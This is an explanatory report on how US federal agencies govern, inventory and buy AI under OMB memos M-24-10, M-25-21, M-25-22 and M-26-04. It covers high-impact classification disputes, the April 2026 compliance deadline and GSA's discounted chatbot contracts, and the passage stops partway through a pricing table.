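# The US federal government's own use of AI: the OMB memos M-24-10 and M-25-21

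## What the two OMB memos require of agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the US government. It issues binding instructions, known as M-memos, to the heads of federal agencies. Two M-memos have set the rules for how agencies may use AI. The Biden administration issued the first, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) on 3 April 2025. Both require each agency to put a named official in charge of AI, publish a list of its AI uses, and apply safeguards where AI strongly influences decisions that matter to people.

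The memos bind agencies because OMB supervises management across the executive branch and Congress ordered it to write them. M-25-21 applies to every executive department and the independent regulatory agencies, but not to the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission or government laboratories run by contractors. In a footnote to each memo, OMB states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone denied benefits partly because of an algorithm may therefore have a case under the benefits statute or the Constitution, but not under the memos. It is up to OMB to object if an agency skips a safeguard.

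The legal authority built up between 2020 and 2023. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a law review article, traces it to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. That order set nine principles for government AI, including lawfulness, accuracy and transparency, and started the practice of listing AI uses. Neither Biden nor Trump has revoked it. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, including guidance on discrimination. OMB had still not done so two years later, when Congress repeated the requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and wrote the list of uses into law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement for minimum safeguards wherever government AI affects rights or safety, and OMB released draft guidance two days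 later.

Trump revoked Order 14110 when he returned to office. Order 14179, issued on 23 January 2025, then gave OMB sixty days to rewrite the memo, and OMB took seventy. The revocation removed one source of authority for the memo, but both statutes still applied, so OMB would have had to issue a memo of some kind whoever was president.

### Offices and deadlines

M-25-21 set a one-year timetable. Some of the duties apply only to CFO Act agencies, the large agencies that the law requires to have a chief financial officer.

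| Days | Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 June 2025 | Every agency | Name or keep a Chief AI Officer |
| 90 | 2 July 2025 | CFO Act agencies | Convene an AI governance board |
| 90 | 2 July 2025 | OMB | Convene the Chief AI Officer Council |
| 180 | 30 September 2025 | CFO Act agencies | Publish an AI strategy |
| 180 | 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 | Every agency | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that it uses no covered AI |
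| 270 | 29 December 2025 | Every agency | Write a generative AI policy; update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy |
| 365 | 3 April 2026 | Every agency outside the intelligence community | Document the safeguards for high-impact AI; publish exemptions from them |

The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) is central to the arrangement and has two jobs that can conflict. The CAIO promotes AI inside the agency, but also keeps the list of AI uses, oversees the safeguards and can waive them. OMB lets an agency appoint an existing official with significant AI expertise, such as the chief information officer. In a CFO Act agency, the CAIO must hold senior executive rank. In other agencies, the CAIO must be at least grade 14 on the civil service scale, one grade lower than M-24-10 required.

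An official at deputy secretary level chairs an agency's AI governance board, with the CAIO as vice-chair and seats for budget, legal, privacy and civil rights staff. M-24-10 also reserved a seat for officials responsible for equity and required the full board to meet at least twice a year, but M-25-21 dropped both provisions. OMB chairs the interagency Chief AI Officer Council, which shares templates and good examples and lapses after five years unless OMB renews it.

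### What the rules leave out

Neither memo covers AI that forms part of a national security system, roughly one used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Other policy governs those systems, and it has been pushing agencies to move faster. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a June 2026 presidential directive that also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

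The intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards even for AI outside such systems, although OMB encourages them to apply the safeguards. They are also exempt from the public list of uses. The Defense Department is exempt only from the list, so it must apply the safeguards to, for example, a tool for screening civilian job applicants, but does not have to list the tool publicly. M-24-10 still required agencies to publish totals for the uses they did not list individually, including the number that affected rights or safety, but M-25-21 does not.

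The rules also exclude basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to build AI for the agency's own use. They don't cover an agency's regulation of other people's AI either. Investigating a company's algorithm does not count as using it, but the rules apply if the agency uses that algorithm to investigate another target.

Within those limits the definition of AI is broad. Both memos take it from a 2019 defense act, and OMB added that no system is too simple to count. Friedler and Selbst point out that this brings in plain statistical models such as logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' risk. Software that only follows rules written by people is outside. (Since September 2026 agencies are under orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the change leaves existing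 legal definitions alone for now.)

### The risk test

The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
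- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

Whether the safeguards apply depends largely on whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision, a term OMB does not define. The memo indicates that human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the covered category. It also indicates that AI can contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, in which case the safeguards do not apply. The same fraud-scoring software may therefore be covered if caseworkers nearly always follow its scores, but not if they only glance at them.

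OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include using facial recognition and other biometric identification in law enforcement, assessing the risk of foreigners seeking entry or asylum, diagnosing patients, detecting fraud in claims on government services, and hiring, promoting and dismissing federal staff. A use that is not on the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition.

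An agency may also determine in writing that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact. "An appropriate agency official" makes the determination and notifies the CAIO, who can overturn it at any time. The memo is not entirely clear about when OMB sees determinations. Its body requires agencies to provide them on request, while the list of actions at the back requires agencies to report them every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification, so far as law and policy allow. Hiring gives an idea of how much discretion agencies have. It is on the list, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

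For a use that is high-impact, there are seven minimum practices:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The agency tests the AI against the outcomes it expects in the real world and prepares a plan to reduce the risks. If the vendor will not hand over the code or the data, the agency can query the system from outside and study the answers.
2. **An impact assessment.** This is the bulk of the paperwork. It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
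3. **Monitoring after deployment**, with periodic human review "where feasible", to catch changes in the system or in the way people use it.
4. **Training for operators**, specific to the system, so that they can interpret its output.
5. **Human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies.** People affected get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may adapt an appeals process it already has.
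7. **Feedback** from users and the public, again "where appropriate".

An agency that does not meet these terms for a particular use must safely stop using the AI function. This is the memo's main sanction, and it applies only to uses the agency has classified as high-impact.

### Pilots and waivers

There are two exceptions to the minimum practices. The first is for pilots of limited scale and duration, which OMB exempts if the CAIO certifies them and the agency tracks the certification centrally. People who may come into contact with the AI should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB doesn't specify how many months or people count as "limited".

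Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer (CAIO) can waive a required practice only after a risk assessment of the specific system in its context. The CAIO must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within thirty days with the evidence, and must certify every year that it still holds. The agency must also publish a summary. These terms are almost word for word those of M-24-10.

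Agencies also write their own AI rules, and may waive them more freely than OMB's. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported in October that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its CAIO waive any requirement of the department's own AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. Outside experts objected. The department must still meet OMB's conditions for waiving a minimum practice.

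### What changed from M-24-10

M-24-10 had two risk categories, rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI. Nine practices applied to both, and another six applied only to rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has one category, high-impact AI, and seven practices. Part of the reduction comes from merging practices. For instance, independent review was a separate practice in M-24-10 and is now a step in the impact assessment.

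M-24-10 had already used the phrase "principal basis" in 2024, before the Trump administration's M-25-21, to define both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. AI counted as rights-impacting only if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific individual or entity. AI whose output directly "produces an action" that could significantly affect safety also counted as safety-impacting, even if it was not a principal basis for a decision. M-25-21 removed this alternative, but its definition of high-impact AI is broader in one respect, because the decision does not have to concern a specific individual or entity.

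The lists of presumed uses changed more than the definitions did. M-24-10 listed a use if AI could "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Only the CAIO personally could remove it, after a documented risk assessment and with a report to OMB within thirty days. Under M-25-21, the presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, and a lower official can make the determination. For example, under M-24-10, a tool that significantly influences immigration detention decisions was presumed to be covered until the CAIO determined otherwise. On a literal reading of M-25-21, the agency can decide that the tool is not a principal basis for those decisions, so the presumption never applies. Friedler and Selbst do not discuss this change, but it may matter more in practice than the merger of the two categories.

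M-25-21 removed one protection for individuals and narrowed another. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a refusal of benefits, and to tell them about any right to appeal. It also required agencies to let people opt out of AI and deal with a human where practicable, except in fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigation. M-25-21 keeps the opt-out only for pilots. It keeps the appeal but drops the notice, which weakens the appeal because people who don't know AI was involved have less reason to ask for human review.

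M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact leaves out elections and education, which were on M-24-10's list. The definition of high-impact AI still includes access to education, so a tool that decides who gets student aid can still qualify, but agencies no longer presume that it does. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and twelve other groups had tried to prevent such removals while OMB was drafting M-25-21. Their letter to OMB's director, *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), named eight kinds of use that they thought the old safeguards rightly covered. The new list omits four of them: detecting emotions, copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, surveillance of schoolchildren, and recommendations about child custody and welfare. It covers the screening of applicants for mortgages and apartments only in part, through federal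 loans and public housing. It still includes limits on protected speech, police use of facial recognition, and decisions about employment.

The groups also asked OMB to keep a rule that an agency should not use AI if the benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". OMB dropped it. Agencies must still write down the expected benefits and likely impacts, but they are no longer told to weigh one against the other.

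M-25-21 drops the words "equity" and "bias", along with some of the duties attached to them. Under M-24-10, an agency had to test whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, check whether the model was using other data as a stand-in for race or age, and reduce disparities that amounted to "harmful bias" even where they were legal. M-25-21 refers instead to unlawful discrimination and to monitoring for violations of civil rights law. This change is in some tension with the statute behind the memo, the AI in Government Act, which, as quoted in the coalition letter, tells OMB to identify best practices for mitigating "any discriminatory impact or bias" against protected groups.

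The memos also set different deadlines. M-24-10 required agencies to meet its practices by 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year on request. Four months after that deadline, OMB rescinded the memo and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the new safeguards. For the year in between, agencies could run high-impact AI without that documentation.

### Continuity or retreat

Friedler and Selbst are struck by how much of M-24-10 survived in M-25-21. The newer memo keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the boards, the public lists and the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler and Selbst argue that any administration needs a document at about this level of detail, because principles like "transparent" and "accountable" are too vague for an agency to act on, and OMB cannot write separate rules for thousands of uses. They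 also acknowledge more practical reasons, such as officials who served in more than one administration and the work of starting over. Friedler is not a neutral judge, having worked in the Biden White House on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 white paper from which M-24-10 borrowed whole phrases, and then on M-24-10 itself.

Their own evidence, however, leads them to conclude that the new memo probably weakened the protections against discrimination on purpose. They concede that many cuts could be mere tidying, since the new memo is a third shorter, at about 9,700 words against 14,700. They add that the administration now counts fewer practices as "unlawful discrimination". In Executive Order 14281 of 2025, Trump rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, without any intent. This is the doctrine that matters most for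 algorithms, because they have no intent to prove.

The administration's stated reason for the rewrite was speed. Order 14179 makes it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and OMB told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and keep safeguards proportionate to the risk. Speed could explain cutting notices and opt-outs, which take time and money. But it is hard to see how the duty to test for unequal error rates, which was also cut, was a bottleneck when OMB kept the impact assessment, the heaviest paperwork in either memo. Friedler and Selbst are right that the administrative machinery changed little, but people subject to agency decisions lost more than their emphasis on continuity suggests.

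On the day M-24-10 came out, the ACLU praised the breadth of its list of presumed uses but complained that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. It also noted that the rules did not cover state agencies, even those that spend federal money. A year later, the ACLU asked OMB to keep the memo's safeguards. M-25-21 retained the national security exclusion, the intelligence exemption and the waivers, and added an exemption for pilots. M-24-10 had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, but it excused agencies from the practices only when they were evaluating a product they might buy or testing under controlled conditions.

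## How agencies classify their AI uses and what the inventories show

Each year, agencies send OMB an inventory of their AI uses and post it online. Outsiders can follow how agencies apply these rules mainly through these inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out what goes into them. Every agency reports except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and an agency that uses no AI posts a notice that it uses none.

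### What goes into an entry

An agency lists uses in development, pilots, uses in operation, and uses it has retired since the last inventory. It includes AI it built or bought, as well as AI embedded in other software. OMB wants agencies to list a use when in doubt. The memo's exclusions for national security systems and research also apply to the inventory, but an agency does list research if it has agreed to move it into operations, or if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals.

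An entry has up to 23 general fields, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor, the training data, any personal information involved and any demographic variables in the model. In one multiple-choice field, the agency states whether the use is high-impact. If the use is high-impact and fully deployed, the agency fills in nine more fields about safeguards such as testing, independent review and appeals. It can leave all nine blank for pilots and for tools it has decided are not high-impact.

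The inventory form has no field for agencies to explain why a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact is not. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) required agencies to report on determinations, extensions and waivers. The 2025 instructions set up a reporting procedure only for waivers, although M-25-21 still requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination.

Agencies may withhold a use from the public version of their inventory where the law allows, but they should remove only the details they cannot release. OMB expressly forbids withholding information to avoid embarrassment.

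Agencies report common commercial tools on a separate list. OMB names twenty everyday purposes, among them drafting documents, generating code, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone with one's face. An agency reports each purpose once, however many of its offices use AI for it, unless the use is high-impact. This reduces paperwork, but it makes the number of entries a poor guide to how much AI federal employees use, because a chatbot with thousands of users may take up one entry, the same as a research project with a handful. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of CFO Act agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

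### How fast the numbers grew

The combined 2025 list, which OMB published in April 2026, has 3,611 uses. Agencies labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. In 2024 they listed 2,133 uses, of which 351 (16.5%) were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the largest totals: 447 at Health and Human Services, 425 at NASA, 367 at Veterans Affairs, 340 at Energy and 314 at Justice. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses.

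Of the 3,611 AI uses in the inventories, nearly 60% of those with a listed stage are pilots or still in development, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

FedScoop put the growth in AI uses since 2024 at nearly 70%, while Government Executive put it at 105%. Both used the same 2025 total but different figures for 2024. The Biden administration's first combined list, in December 2024, had about 1,700 uses, but several agencies had missed the deadline. FedScoop reported that an updated list later reached 2,133. Government Executive's baseline of 1,757 evidently comes from the earlier list, so its figure is less accurate than FedScoop's because it counts uses that agencies reported late as growth.

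Even 70% is too high as a measure of new AI use, largely because NASA went from 18 uses to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. NASA had started listing research and development projects that it had previously left out. Its 2024 figure was also unusually low. According to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials at NASA and the Energy Department said that a clarified definition of research had reduced their totals that year. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51%. NASA has only one high-impact use, so it also accounts for part of the fall in the high-impact share, which is about 14% without NASA.

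Some of the growth is certainly real. GAO found that generative AI uses across eleven agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. The ninefold rise in generative AI uses is hard to explain by definitions, particularly in a year when the definition of research reduced some totals.

### Is an AI that assesses job applicants high-impact?

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact. Its director, Scott Kupor, gave the reasoning in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which sets out a test that agencies can apply to tools such as one that reads résumés, finds the evidence for each required qualification and summarizes it for the hiring official.

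The agency first checks whether the use is in a presumed category, and this one is. It then checks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Kupor thinks it generally is not if the official reviews the underlying documents, compares them with the requirements and justifies the decision from them. An official then records this finding and sends it to the chief AI officer. OPM supplies a fill-in template.

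Kupor argues that the classification depends on where the justification for a decision comes from. If it comes from the official's own review of the record, the AI has only informed the decision. If officials in practice approve whatever the AI produces, or their written reasons just restate the AI's, the output is a principal basis for the decision and the safeguards apply, even if an official signed the decision. Kupor extends this reasoning to tools that score and rank candidates, as long as an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers.

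OPM wanted to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post that accompanied the memo, OPM's chief information officer wrote that agencies had read the high-impact standard too cautiously.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, welcomed the clear instructions but told FedScoop that they let a tool heavily influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. Anex-Ries said that summaries and recommendations about a candidate clearly affect who gets the job, and added that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact as long as they test and monitor it.

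Kupor's reading fits the text of M-25-21, but its assumption about how officials will work is weak. A screening tool saves time because the official doesn't have to read everything, yet Kupor's conditions require the official to consider the entire application. The memo seems inconsistent on this point, since it also calls for enough sampling and quality checks "to support the official's reliance" on the tool. Monitoring the tool in use is the obvious way to find out whether officials rubber-stamp its output, but OMB requires this only once an agency has classified the tool as high-impact.

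An IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts make careful review even harder, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) labeled a résumé-screening tool high-impact. It deployed the tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

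### A disputed fraud detector

Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA) also classified an AI use as "not high-impact", with much less justification. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for an anti-fraud pilot, and it was testing AI to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The managers told SBA's inspector general that the use did not qualify as high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed in an advisory published in September, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was missing from SBA's inventory, and the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

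The inspector general seems to have the better case. OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, so SBA had to show why this use was different. It could have made an argument like Kupor's, for instance that investigators examine each flagged loan afresh. A high-impact label might not have changed much in the short run, because of the exemption for pilots, but the chief AI officer would have had to certify and track this pilot. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

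SBA failed to report its AI for years. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that the agency released its first inventory only that March, although the requirement dates from the 2020 executive order. SBA had a machine learning model for catching fraud in pandemic loans, but from 2021 to 2023 it believed it had nothing to list. Officials had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. In 2024 SBA drew up an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. The staff responsible had left by the time GAO asked why, and had not documented the decision. GAO told SBA to write down who is responsible for the inventory and how to produce it.

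SBA is an extreme case, but other agencies also fell behind. An earlier GAO review of 23 agencies found that only ten had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, including the inventory.

### Which labels changed

Brookings, a think tank, compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see whether agencies had used the new high-impact category to drop safeguards. Some agencies do not give each use a lasting identification number, so Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (85%) became high-impact in 2025 and 32 did not. Another eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 became high-impact in 2025, including some for health care billing and diagnosis.

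Nine of the 32 downgrades are law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

The 85% retention rate covers only 207 uses (175 retained and 32 not), of the 351 that agencies had flagged in 2024. The other 144 may have ended or changed their names, and the comparison cannot show what happened to their safeguards.

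The 2025 inventory also lists 110 uses in a new class, "presumed high-impact but determined not to be". Many agencies again relied on the "principal basis" test. FedScoop reported in January that the Department of Homeland Security applied it to ELITE, a Palantir tool, on the grounds that the tool produces only standardized address data. Even if that description is fair, an address can matter a great deal to the person who lives there if immigration officers use it to decide where to go. The inventory does not make clear how much officers rely on the tool's output.

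Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventories, told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who helped write M-24-10, said that it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover many trivial tools, such as the search engine an official uses to find a file. M-24-10's phrase for its presumed uses, "control or significantly influence", was between the two. Agencies could also read the present wording less narrowly, because OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows an AI output to be one of several.

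Readers of the inventories can rarely check these judgments because the descriptions are typically a single sentence long, as Sanders and Schneier (2026) found in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. One entry is for a Bureau of Prisons system, still in development, to predict which new inmates will misbehave. Whether the system is reasonable depends on its data, its error rate and what staff do with its predictions. Sanders and Schneier point to Canada, which requires a detailed account of risks and benefits for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens.

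The safeguard fields should fill some of this gap for high-impact uses, but Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information. Timing may explain part of this, because agencies were due to post their inventories in January 2026 but had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by the deadline and checked their inventories. The table draws on the resulting story, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

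| Agency | What it did around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Labelled one use high-impact, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
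| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but had not completed the independent review |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels; said it had not had to end any use |
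| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update |

The Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do, and it is the best evidence that the deadline had some effect. Its 90 uses include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Friedler was still disappointed and told FedScoop that the department had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024.

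Energy and the EPA changed the labels on some uses instead, which M-25-21 allows. Energy's changes may have been justified, since its two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an office assistant is an odd thing to call high-impact. But the labels changed in the same month as the deadline, so it is unclear whether the agencies changed them because of a new assessment or because paperwork was missing.

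Almost no agencies reported waivers. The Department of Energy reported that the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the department also lists the tool as not high-impact, in which case it didn't need a waiver.

The silence of Homeland Security and Justice matters most because their AI can contribute to someone's arrest or detention. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to identify people by photographing them and checking their faces against a database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than fifty days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had had a year's notice.

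Homeland Security published an update in July 2026 that filled in most of the missing safeguard fields for its fifty-odd high-impact uses. FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its safeguard answers. ICE had moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and removed its safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed.

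Some changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE retired the "Hurricane Score", a model it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond. The update does not show what protections were in place between April and July, when OMB required agencies to comply or stop using the AI.

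Justice does not appear to have published a comparable update. According to Brookings, 170 of its uses, more than half, support law enforcement.

### The next inventories

No instructions for the 2026 inventory are publicly known, though OMB may have issued them privately. OMB did not publish the 2025 instructions in advance either, and FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* relied on a copy the outlet had obtained. Those instructions originally required agencies to submit their inventories to OMB by 4 November and post them on their websites by 2 December, but a 43-day government shutdown pushed the dates back to 22 December and 28 January.

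M-25-21 requires agencies to inventory their AI uses every year. GAO points out that the Advancing American AI Act requires inventories only through 2027, while OMB's guidance has no end date. Unless Congress extends the act, the inventories will depend after 2027 on Executive Order 13960 and OMB's memo, both of which a president can withdraw without Congress's approval.

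## How the government buys AI: acquisition memos and GSA contracts

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies and usually can't look inside what they have bought, which limits how far they can apply the minimum practices in M-25-21. A Veterans Affairs hospital that uses a vendor's model to help read breast exams has to test the model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The hospital needs access to the model or to the vendor's own results for the testing, and it has to know when the vendor changes something in order to monitor the model. The vendor may have little reason to help with either unless the contract requires it, and such a term is hard to add after signing.

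OMB has issued separate memos on what AI contracts should contain. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, turns some of that guidance into terms and prices.

### From planning to close-out under M-25-22

OMB's first acquisition memo, M-24-18 of September 2024, applied to solicitations (invitations to bid) that agencies issued from 23 March 2025. Its replacement, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, came out eleven days after that date, together with M-25-21. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House statement (2025).

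M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo. It also applies when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract, as the National Law Review pointed out. Otherwise, an older contract can run to its end on its original terms. The memo excludes national security systems and common commercial software in which AI is only one feature among many.

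The memo covers each stage of a purchase. At the planning stage, the agency brings together its acquisition, IT, security, privacy and legal staff, lists the risks, and works out whether the planned use is likely to be high-impact. If so, it should tell bidders, so that they can include the cost of testing and documentation in their prices. Before awarding the contract, the agency should test the competing products where practicable.

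Most of the protection comes from the terms of the contract itself:

- **Data.** The vendor may not use the agency's non-public data, or the outputs, to train public or commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.
- **Lock-in.** The agency should be able to move its data and models to another supplier, with help from the vendor and clear pricing.
- **Safeguards.** For high-impact uses, the vendor has to meet terms that let the agency comply with the minimum practices, including regular testing and monitoring.
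- **Changes.** The vendor gives notice before it adds new AI features.

During the contract, the agency checks the system's performance and decides when it would stop using it. At close-out, the agency secures continued access to its data and to anything the system produced from that data.

OMB also tells agencies to make the most of AI "developed and produced in the United States", so far as the law allows. This preference is vague. For instance, it's unclear whether a product counts as American if a US company built it by adapting a foreign model. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause, didn't resolve the ambiguity because it defined "American AI Systems" by repeating OMB's phrase.

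These terms are sensible, but each agency still has to negotiate them. A small agency has little leverage to get change notices from a very large software company, which is a good argument for having GSA write a standard clause.

### M-26-04 and "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) only if it follows two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires it not to slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can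 readily see them.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued on 11 December 2025, contains the instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists exemptions for free open-source licences and for models that a contractor uses only incidentally, for its own administration.

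At a minimum, an agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar technical summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. It can also ask for more, such as how the vendor trained the model, how the model scored on tests for bias, and what a reseller changed. The executive order tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. It also requires contracts to include a duty to comply with the two principles and a term that makes the vendor pay to decommission the model if the agency terminates the contract because the vendor did not comply and did not fix the problem.

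Russell Vought, OMB's director, presented the memo as a way to increase trust in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The disclosures also have a use beyond politics, because agencies need model cards and test results for the impact assessment in M-25-21 and now have a standard reason to ask for them.

Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, objected that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts too little scrutiny. A deeper problem is that there is no agreed test for neutrality. A vendor can measure whether a model gets dates and statistics right, but whether an answer about immigration is "ideological" depends a good deal on who reads it. A vendor that can't tell in advance what would breach the contract will probably tune its model to please whichever administration is buying.

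M-26-04 is also odd given the changes to M-25-21. OMB wants to know whether a chatbot leans left or right, but it has dropped the requirement to test for unequal error rates, a kind of bias that seems much more likely to cost someone money.

### OneGov: a dollar per agency

GSA started its OneGov programme in 2025 to buy software for the government as a whole. Agencies had mostly bought through resellers and negotiated separately, which GSA thought wasted the government's buying power. In August and September 2025, OneGov made several AI deals at almost no cost to agencies. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency on 6 August. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the same product had cost $191 per user per year (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

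Other companies followed within weeks. On 12 August, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google offered Gemini for $0.47, and GSA described xAI's $0.42 offer of Grok as its lowest-priced and longest so far. Microsoft and Perplexity also made promotional offers. Most of the big offers were due to end by 30 September 2026.

| Company | Offer in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
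|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | $1 | 40% off usage charges |
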